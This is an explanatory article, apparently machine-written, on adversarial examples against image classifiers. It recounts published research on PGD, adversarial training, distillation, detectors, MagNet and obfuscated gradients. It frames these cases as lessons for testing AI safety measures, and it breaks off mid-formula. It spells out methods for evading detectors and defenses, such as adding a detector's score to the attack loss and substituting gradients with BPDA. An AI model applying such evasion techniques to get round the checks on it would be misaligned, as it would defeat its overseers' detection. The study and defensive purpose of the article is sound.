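# Broken defenses against adversarial examples and what they teach about testing AI safety measures

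## Adversarial examples and what a defense against them claims

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, an attacker changes the brightness of a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to see, and a program that had labeled the picture correctly now labels it "ostrich". Researchers have known of this weakness in neural networks since 2013. They have published many defenses, which are changes to a model or its surroundings meant to stop such inputs from succeeding, but few have held up. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing a defense are quickly shown to be incorrect. In the best-known episode, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested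 nine defenses that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted and got past seven of them, six completely and one in part. Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, have since cited this record as a reason to distrust any safety measure that has only passed its own authors' tests. Whether they are right depends largely on what a defense claims and what counts as breaking it.

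### Why tiny changes are enough

Each color image in CIFAR-10, a widely used test collection, has 32 by 32 pixels and is a list of 3,072 numbers, which give the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel. An image classifier turns this list into a score for each possible label, such as CIFAR-10's ten labels, which include airplane, dog and truck, and outputs the label with the highest score. The scores depend on the classifier's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Training uses a loss, written L(θ, x, y), which is a number that is large when a classifier with weights θ scores the true label y of image x poorly. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Training moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

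An attacker holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels to increase the loss. If x is the original image, x′ is an adversarial example when it is close to x by some agreed measure of distance and the classifier's predicted label for x′ differs from the true label of x.

The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output it. They got AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, to label one picture after another an "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 levels an ordinary image file can store. Many of these images also fooled networks that had a different number of layers or were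 trained on different pictures. In computer security, where attackers are real people with something to gain, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors. Their paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first appeared at a conference in 2013.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple explanation of why changes this small matter. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of its 3,072 inputs by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. Every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and an attacker can change each input by at most ε = 0.031, about 8 of the 256 brightness levels. The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by 0.031 and lowers every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change then raises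 the score by 0.031 × 0.01 = 0.00031, and all 3,072 together raise it by about 0.95. In general the shift is ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs, so it grows with the number of inputs even when the limit on each one stays the same.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin flip decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.031, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is 0.00031 × √3,072, about 0.017, or one fifty-fifth of what the attacker achieves. Experiments on real networks show a similar gap. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and a network still got about half of them right. Deliberate changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. A developer who tests a model on noisy images therefore learns very little about how well it will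 withstand deliberate attacks.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to it, because designers choose components that behave almost linearly to make training easier. Their main evidence was the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack built on that assumption. It computes the gradient of the loss once, then moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.1, the attack caused errors on 87% of test images for one CIFAR-10 network.

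### The standard attack

One step in a straight line is a crude search. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which became the standard attack, takes many small steps and corrects its course after each. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) popularized the following version.

1. Start from the image x plus a random change within the allowed limit ε.
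2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value.
3. Move each value by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any value now lies more than ε from where it stood in x, put it back at the edge of the allowed range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times. If the result does not fool the model, start again from another random point.

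As a formula, one round is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))), where Π stands for the projection. (The method climbs the loss, so "descent" is a slight misnomer; it descends on the negative of the loss.)

Biggio and colleagues had already used the core of this procedure. They followed the gradient of the detector's score and projected the result back whenever it exceeded a maximum distance. They also ran into its main weakness. The search could stall where the score was flat, in a region where the detector had seen no training data, and end with a file that the detector still flagged. To counter this, they added a term to the objective that drew the search toward files resembling known harmless ones. PGD depends on the quality of the gradients it follows, and some defenses degrade those gradients without removing the adversarial examples, an effect known as gradient masking.

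### Adversarial training

An obvious defense is to train a model on the adversarial images it gets wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 with their one-step attack, giving equal weight to clean and altered images. On handwritten digits, the error rate on one-step adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained networks on images with random noise of the same size, and the error rate stayed at 86% or higher.

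Mądry and colleagues put the idea in a more general form. Adversarial training, as they define it, looks for the weights that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y),

where δ ranges over all changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the worst allowed change to this image. The outer minimum is the developer's: find weights for which even the worst change does little harm. In practice the developer attacks each batch of training images with PGD, using the network as it stands at that moment, and then updates the weights on the altered images with their correct labels. The network changes, so the next batch needs fresh attacks.

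The formula guarantees that if the inner maximum is small for an image, no allowed change to that image fools the network. But nobody computes the inner maximum exactly. PGD gives only a lower bound, so it may miss a worse change. To find out how much it misses, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The losses it reached clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that isolated worse points might exist and invited others to attack their networks. Their result is good evidence about gradient-based search and weaker evidence about other kinds of search.

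The choice of training attack mattered because networks trained against the one-step attack at large ε learned to handle its narrow set of images but had no resistance to PGD. Adversarial training also lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean images, from 95.2% with normal training to 87.3%. Here is how the adversarially trained network performed when each pixel value could change by at most 8 levels.

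| Attack | How the attacker made the images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 87.3% |
| One step | on the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | on the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | on the network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | on a copy trained only on clean images | 86.0% |

Every row describes the same network and the same limit on the attacker's changes. A paper that stopped at the second row would have reported 56%, which is wrong by at least ten points.

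### What a defense claims

The numbers in the table are values of robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Carlini's lecture slides, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, show that the code for measuring robust accuracy differs only slightly from the code for an ordinary test. The ordinary test runs the model on the test images, while the adversarial test first passes those images through an attack, which also takes the model as an input. The result therefore depends on which attack is used. A developer wants to know the lowest accuracy over all attacks the rules permit, but any experiment gives only an upper bound on it.

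The threat model sets out the limits on what an attacker knows and may change, and what he is trying to achieve. He may want any wrong label, or one particular wrong label, which is harder to get. The limit on changes is usually a perturbation budget, the ε of the examples above, together with a way of measuring distance. The most common measure, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single input value; another, ℓ2, is the straight-line distance between the original input and the altered one. Small budgets suit photographs, since a tiny change leaves a dog looking like a dog. They suit malware less well because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, the altered program can look as different as the attacker likes, provided it still does its damage.

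Attacks fall into two main settings, depending on what the attacker knows. In a white-box setting, the attacker knows the model's weights and the defense. In a black-box setting, the attacker does not know the weights, but may be able to send the model inputs and see its answers, or know something about its training data. Biggio and colleagues made much the same distinction in 2013 between perfect and limited knowledge, and the taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, still classifies attacks of this kind as white-box or black-box.

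With these parts in hand one can write down a claim that somebody else could refute. The figures below are the ones Athalye and colleagues list for adversarial training in its PGD form:

> The model correctly classifies at least 47% of images in the CIFAR-10 test set against an attacker who knows the weights and the defense and may change each input value by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 (ℓ∞ distance).

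The claim is vague if any part is missing. Without the dataset, nobody knows which images to attack, and without ε, anyone can claim to refute it by painting over the picture. An attacker who rotates the images and lowers accuracy to 10% has learned something useful about the model but has not broken this claim, because it doesn't cover rotation. To break it, an attacker must stay within the limits and bring accuracy below 47%.

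A certified defense makes a stronger claim because it comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated budget succeeds, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. For example, no allowed change can move the score of the linear classifier from earlier by more than about 0.95. If the classifier chooses between two labels by whether the score is above or below zero, an image that scores 2 keeps its label under any allowed attack. The calculation is much harder for deep networks. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where developers can get them, but they reported in 2019 that verifying even modestly sized networks was often computationally infeasible, and that the best uncertified defenses often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude greater than anything a proof could then cover. They also noted that the proofs generally cover a specific set of images, so a user who supplies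 a new image gets no guarantee about it.

### The attacker's advantage

Without a proof, a defense rests on evidence, which can refute its claim more easily than establish it. One attack that brings accuracy below 47% is enough to refute the claim about CIFAR-10, but to establish it, the defender would have to show that no allowed attack does so. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason. Testing every allowed version of an image is infeasible. With 8 levels of movement either way, each of the 3,072 values has up to 17 settings, so the number of allowed versions of a single small image can have about 3,780 digits. The noise experiments suggest that random sampling helps little. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random tests have about a one in a thousand chance of finding a failure.

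So the defender has to search as an attacker would and decide how much that attacker knows. Security engineers have long followed the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held in the 19th century that a cipher should remain secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Attackers can learn a design through leaks or reverse engineering. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning, saying that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the defense works and can build an attack around it (an adaptive attack). They also argue that a model that withstands attackers with full knowledge will withstand those with less, but the reverse does not hold.

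One can object that many real attackers never see a model's weights. In the table, the same seven-step attack left accuracy at 50.0% when the attacker used the network itself and at 64.2% when the attacker had only a separately trained copy, so secrecy preserved about 14 points of accuracy. That protection lasts only until somebody obtains the weights or trains a closer imitation, and a developer has no good way of knowing when that has happened.

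Kerckhoffs's principle allows a defense to keep a key secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers that the defense draws afresh for every input qualify, as long as the attacker is allowed to know the distribution they come from. A single fixed vector added to all of the model's outputs does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the output he expected from the output he sees.

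## What makes an attack adaptive, and the first defenses it broke

An adaptive attack is one designed after a defense is complete, using knowledge of how that defense works. An attacker who has read the defender's code but runs an existing attack unchanged is not carrying out an adaptive attack.

A static attack is one that existed before the defense did. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) describes the static attacker as someone who does not know about any defense and uses existing methods. In a transferred attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on one model and submits them to another. The attack is static if the first model is an ordinary, undefended network, and adaptive if the attacker builds a copy of the defense and makes the examples against that.

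A strong generic attack may use the defended model's weights and take thousands of steps, but it is not adaptive if nobody has checked whether part of the defense interferes with the search. Sometimes a generic attack is enough. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) ran an existing attack, unmodified, on a defense that added random noise to the training images and capped the network's internal signals. The attack succeeded every time, with changes only 20 to 30% larger than an undefended network required. But when a generic attack fails, the defense may be sound or the attack may be poorly suited to it.

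### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to train a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train a second network of the same size as the first. The second network learns from the first one's probabilities, such as "80% a seven, 20% a one", instead of plain labels. They hoped this would make the network's output change more smoothly as the image changes.

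A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns its raw scores Z into probabilities:

probability of label i = exp(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ/T).

The temperature T is normally 1. Defensive distillation raises it to as much as 100 while both networks train, then returns it to 1 when the second network goes into use. Papernot and colleagues reported that the defense cut the success rate of an attack that changes a few pixels at a time from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

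That same month Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, showed why the pixel attack had failed. A network trained at temperature 100 learns to produce scores about 100 times larger, to offset the division by T. Suppose an ordinary network scores the right label 5 points above some other label. The softmax then gives the other label e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, of the right label's probability. With scores 100 times larger, the fraction is e⁻⁵⁰⁰, roughly 10⁻²¹⁷, which the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the probabilities rounds to zero too, so an attack that follows it has no direction to move in. Attacks that used the raw scores avoided this problem, but the pixel attack weighed all changes in score equally, even those too small to affect the probabilities. The larger scores made that flaw much worse.

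Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T before the softmax, took the gradient of the result, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against the distilled network, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average, and succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network. They warn that this comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it provides no evidence that distillation helped.

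A month later they published a more general method. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared seven loss functions and settled on one that uses the raw scores:

ℓ(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

Here t is the wrong label the attacker wants. The loss is positive while any other label scores higher than t and reaches zero when t ties the highest of them. The number κ sets how far t's score must exceed the others before the loss stops falling. The attack minimizes ‖x′ − x‖² + c·ℓ(x′), the squared ℓ2 distance from the original image plus the loss multiplied by a weight c. It found adversarial examples for every image against distilled networks. Distillation raised the average ℓ2 distance on CIFAR-10 from 0.33 to 0.60. Carlini and Wagner call the benefit marginal. Nearly doubling the distance is some benefit, but a change of 0.60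 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values moves each by less than 3 of 256 brightness levels.

They also repeated an experiment that had seemed to support the defense. With the old attack, success had dropped from 91% at temperature T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. With the new attack, temperature had no relation to how much an attacker had to change an input (the correlation was −0.05), so the earlier drop had come from the old attack malfunctioning more at higher temperatures.

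Carlini and Wagner then got past distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an undefended network, with κ raised to 40 so that it misclassified them with high confidence, and found that nearly all of them also fooled the distilled network. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision (2018)*, a survey, notes that distillation can be seen as an example of gradient masking.

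### Ten detectors

By 2017 no defense could reliably classify adversarial examples correctly, and several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. They used attackers with perfect and limited knowledge, as Biggio and colleagues had done, and added a zero-knowledge attacker, who does not know there is a detector. Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and training method but not its weights. For the zero-knowledge tests they used their own attack from the year before, which by then was the standard strong generic attack.

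The table shows how four of the detectors did against older attacks, that generic attack, and the same attack aimed at the detector. The last column gives the adversarial images' average ℓ2 distance from the originals, first without the detector and then with it.

| Detector | Older attacks caught | Generic attack caught | Distance needed to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" label (MNIST) | nearly 100% | 98.5% | 2.05 → 2.26 |
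| Second network that inspects the image (MNIST) | nearly 100% | 98% | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Second network that inspects inner layers (CIFAR-10) | 99% | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Disagreement between randomized runs (MNIST) | 96% | 75% | 2.05 → 3.68 |

Carlini and Wagner found that six of the ten defenses did significantly worse than their authors believed, even against an attacker unaware of them. Against a fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two added a useful amount, but only on simple images.

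### Adding the detector's score to the loss

One of these detectors, which Feinman and three co-authors proposed, shows how an informed attacker works. Just before a network computes its scores, it reduces the image to a list of numbers, h(x), that summarizes what the earlier layers have found. The detector compares this summary with those of the training images s that have the label the network has just given:

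K(x) = average over s of exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖²/σ²),

where σ sets how close counts as close. K is high when x resembles many training images with its label and near zero when it resembles none. The detector flags x if K(x) falls below a threshold, and on MNIST it caught the generic attack.

That attack had only been trying to change the label while staying near the original image. Carlini and Wagner added a third aim, so that the attacker now minimizes

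‖x′ − x‖² + c·( ℓ(x′) + ℓ_det(x′) ), with ℓ_det(x′) = max( −log K(x′) − m, 0 ).

The new term is large when x′ looks unusual to the detector. They set m to the median of −log K over the training images, so the term reaches zero once x′ looks more typical than half of them, and the attack gains nothing from making x′ look more normal than that. The logarithm matters because K can vary over many orders of magnitude, and no single weight c would suit a term that varied that much.

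The weight c sets how much extra distance the attacker will accept to remove a penalty. The search minimizes the squared distance plus c times the penalty. Suppose, for illustration, that the original image has a penalty of 8 and that the nearest image with no penalty is at distance 3.81, a squared distance of 14.5. With c = 1, the sum is 8 for the original and 14.5 for the evading image, so the original is better. With c = 2, the sum for the original rises to 16, so the evading image is better. It is still better with c = 1,000, but the first steps then follow the penalty and almost ignore distance, so the search tends to end up farther away than necessary. The attacker therefore looks for the smallest c that works, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success.

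Carlini and Wagner ran the attack in two stages. They first made an ordinary adversarial example, which the detector usually flagged, and then used it as the starting point for optimizing the full loss. This let them use one weight for changing the label and another for evading the detector. To save time, they computed K from 100 random training images, less than 5% of the total. The attack evaded the detector on MNIST at an average distance of 3.81, compared with 2.05 on an undefended network. It worked equally well when the attacker had only 5% of the training data and the defender had used the other 95%.

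Carlini and Wagner concede that a person can begin to notice the change to a digit at a distortion of 3.81. They measured how much an attacker had to change the image, not how often attacks succeeded within a fixed limit on the change, so a narrower claim about small changes to MNIST digits might have held up. On CIFAR-10 the detector failed even against ordinary adversarial examples, which had a higher K than the original image in 80% of cases.

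The obvious way to add a detector to the loss can also fail. Feinman and co-authors' other detector runs the network many times with a random part switched off each time (a technique called dropout), and flags images on which the runs disagree. Carlini and Wagner first treated "flagged" as an eleventh label and told the attack to avoid it. This had worked on other detectors, but this one still caught 60% of the attacks. The measure of disagreement was computed from probabilities, not raw scores, and its size varied so much that no weight c worked. They then dropped the measure from the loss and looked for images that many randomized versions of the network would all misclassify in the same way, since such images produce no disagreement. This succeeded 98% of the time, so stopping after the first attempt would have made the detector look much stronger than it was. On CIFAR-10 the attacker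 had to make changes about five times as large as before, though still imperceptible, and Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

### What a detection rate on old attacks measures

A detection rate describes only the images that one particular attack produces. If the attack was not designed to avoid a detector, its images will carry whatever traces its method leaves, and a detector built to find those traces will do well. But an attacker needs only one image that stays within his budget, fools the classifier and escapes the detector. The detection rate on old attacks gives almost no information about whether such an image exists, because nobody was looking for one when making the test images.

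The extra-label detector in the table shows this most clearly, because both tests used the same attack algorithm. The detector caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner made by attacking the unprotected network. When they ran the attack on the network with the detector built in, it succeeded every time, with changes to the inputs about 10% larger.

Another detector looked for a statistical pattern that adversarial digits had and natural ones lacked. Carlini and Wagner traced the pattern to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in natural MNIST images because the digits sit in the middle of the frame. The attack had been making these pixels slightly brighter. An attacker who knows this might leave the border alone. The pattern was a real difference between the two sets of images, but it depended on MNIST's blank borders and disappeared on CIFAR-10,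 whose images have none.

Testing a defense against old attacks is still useful, and Carlini and Wagner recommend it as a first step, because a defense that fails needs no further study.

### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017) recognized part of this problem in *MagNet*. They argued that a detector trained on one attack's output is unlikely to recognize another's, so they trained theirs only on ordinary images. MagNet uses autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input from a simpler internal summary. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary digits copies them well but copies strange pictures badly. MagNet rejects inputs that copy badly and passes copies of the rest to the classifier. The copying is meant to remove small malicious changes.

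Meng and Chen tested ten attacks, all aimed at the classifier without MagNet. With MagNet, accuracy on MNIST was above 99% against nine of them and 92% against the tenth. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%, and MagNet restored it to 93.7%. Meng and Chen acknowledged that an attacker who knew the autoencoder's weights could bring accuracy back to zero. They claimed to defend against a "graybox" attacker, who knows MagNet's design and training data but not its weights.

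To support it, Meng and Chen trained eight autoencoders and had MagNet pick one at random. An attack built on one autoencoder almost always succeeded against that one and failed more than 90% of the time against the others, for an average accuracy of about 80%. Most of that accuracy comes from the attacker having only a one-in-eight chance of preparing for the autoencoder MagNet picks. Meng and Chen wrote that a real attacker would have to fool all of the autoencoders at once, but they did not test that. They also removed the detectors for this experiment, because their attack could handle only one network.

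Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet filled both gaps. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and minimized

‖x′ − x‖² + c·Σⱼ ℓⱼ(x′) + d·Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0 ),

where ℓⱼ is the label loss after autoencoder j has copied the image, Dⱼ measures how badly it copies the image, and τⱼ is the level at which it would reject it. The two penalties have separate weights, c and d, and the attack searches for both at once. They set their thresholds to reject 1% of ordinary images, where MagNet rejected 0.1%, so that anything that passed their copies would probably pass the real one. They then submitted the finished images to a MagNet whose weights they had not used. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10, and the average distance rose only from 1.64 to 2.25 and from 0.30 to 0.45. It was a transferred attack and an adaptive one. Meng and Chen had conceded that their good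 results might reflect weak attacks, and Carlini and Wagner showed that they did.

### Combining weak defenses

If each defense makes attacks a little harder, combining several might make them much harder. Warren He and colleagues tested this idea on three combinations, using samples of 100 images and dropping any that the classifier already got wrong.

Feature squeezing, the best known of the three, runs the classifier on the original image, on a version with fewer brightness levels and on a smoothed version, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. Its tests included strong attacks. A simplified version reached 98.8% detection accuracy on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10 against several of Carlini and Wagner's attacks, but all of those attacks were static.

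Rounding brightness levels gives an attacker no useful gradient, because a tiny change to a pixel usually rounds to the same value. He and colleagues therefore searched using the gradients of the original and smoothed versions, and checked candidates against the full detector, rounding included. They succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10 the average distance rose from 0.214 to 0.601, and the altered images had a lower disagreement score than the originals (0.168 against 0.225). On MNIST the distance rose from 1.38 to 4.76. He and colleagues still describe this distance as very small, but it is above 3.81, the distance at which Carlini and Wagner thought people would begin to notice the changes.

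The other combinations did no better. One combined classifiers that each specialize in some of the labels with a generalist, and fooling it took changes 81% larger than fooling a single MNIST classifier. He and colleagues built the last one from three of the ten detectors and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. The attack used the highest of the three detectors' scores as its penalty, so it always targeted the detector closest to catching it. The distance on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.18.

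He and colleagues attribute this last result to transfer, because images that fool one detector often fool the others. Transfer can only be part of the explanation, since it was uneven in their own tests. Images built to fool the detector in the table that runs a second network on the picture itself also fooled Feinman's density detector 96% of the time, but images built against Feinman's detector fooled that second network only 21% of the time. Three detectors with different blind spots would catch most images from an old attack that ignored them. An attacker who optimizes against all three searches directly for images that fool them all, which can work as long as some such images exist.

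This leaves open whether combining many more defenses, deliberately made different from one another, would shrink the overlap enough to matter. *ATHENA* (2020) proposes this, using classifiers that each learn from a differently transformed copy of the data and then vote. Two of He and colleagues' combinations had only two or three parts, so they are little evidence either way. The set of specialists is weak evidence against the approach, because it had 21 classifiers on MNIST and the attack made every classifier that could vote for the chosen wrong label do so.

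## Obfuscated gradients and the seven ICLR 2018 defenses

By the end of 2017, researchers commonly tested new defenses with strong iterative attacks such as PGD and Carlini and Wagner's, and several reported that these attacks failed. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted 13 defense papers for its 2018 meeting, according to slides from a talk by Athalye and colleagues. They tested nine of these defenses and found that seven had only made the attacks malfunction. Their study won a best paper award at another leading conference that year.

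They left out two papers with mathematical proofs of robustness and one that claimed to resist only black-box attacks. (They do not name the thirteenth.) They included a paper by Ma and co-authors on recognizing adversarial examples, although Ma's group told them the work was not meant as a defense.

Athalye and colleagues attacked each defense under the threat model from its paper, with the same limit on changes to the image. They assumed an attacker who knows the weights, the defense and the distribution of any random numbers it uses, but not the numbers it will draw. They point out that imperceptible adversarial examples are often easy to find outside a paper's threat model, but such examples would not show that its claims were wrong. If a paper reported results on MNIST and a harder dataset, they attacked the harder one. For the two papers that used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs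 in 1,000 categories, the attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman would not be a meaningful failure. They also reproduced the original results with the original attacks, and showed their own results to the researchers who had proposed the defenses.

### Gradient masking by design

Gradient masking was already a familiar problem from defenses such as defensive distillation. Athalye and colleagues introduced a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for masking that a defense's design makes inevitable. For example, a defense that rounds every pixel before classifying the image has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, whatever the network has learned. Training a network on one-step attacks, by contrast, may or may not produce misleading gradients.

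Athalye and colleagues found three kinds of obfuscated gradients. *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong because the defense contains an operation with no useful slope, such as rounding, or because of numerical errors. *Stochastic gradients* differ from one run to the next because the defense makes random choices. *Vanishing or exploding gradients* become extremely small or large because the defense feeds its output back into itself many times before classifying the image. Each kind stops an attack that follows the gradient, but the researchers had a way to recover a usable direction in each case.

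### Replacing a step that has no slope

A computer calculates a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the network and records what each step produces. The backward pass starts from the loss and works back to the pixels, multiplying by the slope of each step. If one step has a slope of zero, the product is zero.

Many defenses put such a step in front of an ordinary classifier f. They first clean the image with some function g and then compute f(g(x)). The cleaned image has to look like the original, or the classifier would do badly on ordinary pictures, so g(x) ≈ x. Athalye and colleagues exploit this with a technique they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). They run the real g on the forward pass, but on the backward pass they treat g as the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. At a point x̂ this gives

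∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ₓ f(x), with the right-hand side evaluated at x = g(x̂).

As a toy example, suppose an "image" is a single number x between 0 and 1, and a classifier labels it "cat" when its score is positive and "dog" when negative. The score is 2g(x) − 1, where g rounds x to one decimal place. The original image is x = 0.56, so g(x) = 0.6 and the score is 0.2, which means "cat". The attacker may change x by at most ε = 0.12, so x can end up anywhere from 0.44 to 0.68.

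The true gradient at 0.56 is zero, because a slightly larger or smaller x still rounds to 0.6, so PGD would not move. An attacker using BPDA treats g as the identity on the backward pass, which gives an estimated gradient of 2 for the score. Because this gradient is positive, the attacker lowers x in steps of 0.03 to lower the score.

| x | Real score, 2g(x) − 1 | Score without rounding, 2x − 1 |
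|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 0.53 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.47 | 0 | −0.06 |
| 0.44 | −0.2 | −0.12 |

At 0.44, the edge of the allowed range, the score has changed sign and the classifier outputs "dog". The real score stays at 0 for three steps along the way, and the search keeps moving during those steps only because the substitute gradient is still 2.

The last column shows why the attacker has to keep the rounding in the forward pass. An attacker who dropped it from both passes would see a negative score at 0.47 and stop there, even though the real score is 0. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the non-differentiable step on both passes in attacks on real defenses, the attack was completely ineffective against one of the nine and many times less effective against another than replacing the step on the backward pass alone.

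The identity function does not work when a step's output looks nothing like its input. The attacker instead finds a smooth function h that approximates the step and uses h only on the backward pass. The gradients are slightly wrong with either function, so the attack usually needs more iterations.

### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, reported the most impressive numbers of the group. One of them was Ian Goodfellow, and the defense aimed to break the near-linearity that he had blamed for adversarial examples in 2014. It replaces each brightness value x with a row of l ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer:

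τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise.

With l = 10, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because 0.66 is above 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6. A small change in x usually doesn't change the code, so gradients with respect to x are useless.

Buckman and colleagues could not run ordinary gradient descent on such inputs, so they built an attack that searches over the codes. They also used this attack for adversarial training. They reported 79.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest white-box attack they knew, up from a previous best of 50.00%.

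Their own black-box test already contradicted the result. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the thermometer network's accuracy to 67%. An attacker with the weights can also run this black-box attack, so the defense's true robust accuracy could not have been above 67%. Athalye and colleagues list black-box attacks outperforming white-box attacks among five warning signs that an attack is malfunctioning.

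To attack the encoding with BPDA, they needed a smooth stand-in for τ, and used

τ̂(x)ₖ = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 ).

For x = 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and then zeros. Rounding every nonzero entry up to 1 recovers the thermometer code. The stand-in has a slope of 1 for every mark below x, so the attacker can tell which way to change x.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each value could change by at most 0.031.

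| Network | Buckman and colleagues' attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Without adversarial training, the encoding added no measurable robustness. With adversarial training, the network reached 30% accuracy under attack, according to the published version of the study by Athalye and colleagues (an earlier version had 20%). Adversarial training alone gets close to 50%, so adding the encoding made the network easier to attack. Adversarial training is only as good as the attack that generates its examples, and Buckman and colleagues used a weak one. They then measured the result with the same attack, so the test could not reveal the problem.

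### Two more cases of shattered gradients

Guo and co-authors cleaned ImageNet pictures before classifying them. They tried five methods:

- cropping and rescaling at random, and averaging the answers
- reducing the number of brightness levels
- JPEG compression
- dropping pixels at random and filling the gaps smoothly
- "quilting", which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs

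The strongest defenses from Guo and colleagues kept over 60% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. They failed to find a successful white-box attack and attributed this to the attacker not knowing the random choices. Athalye and colleagues attacked each defense with BPDA (using the identity function), by averaging over the random choices, or with both. Against the strongest defense, at the smallest perturbation limit Guo and colleagues had considered, the attack made the network give the attacker's chosen label every time.

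Ma and co-authors' detector measures how crowded the neighborhood of an image is. It compares the image with a batch of clean ones, using the signals inside the network, and finds the k nearest. If rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest, the detector computes

LID(x) = −( (1/k) Σᵢ log( rᵢ / rₖ ) )⁻¹,

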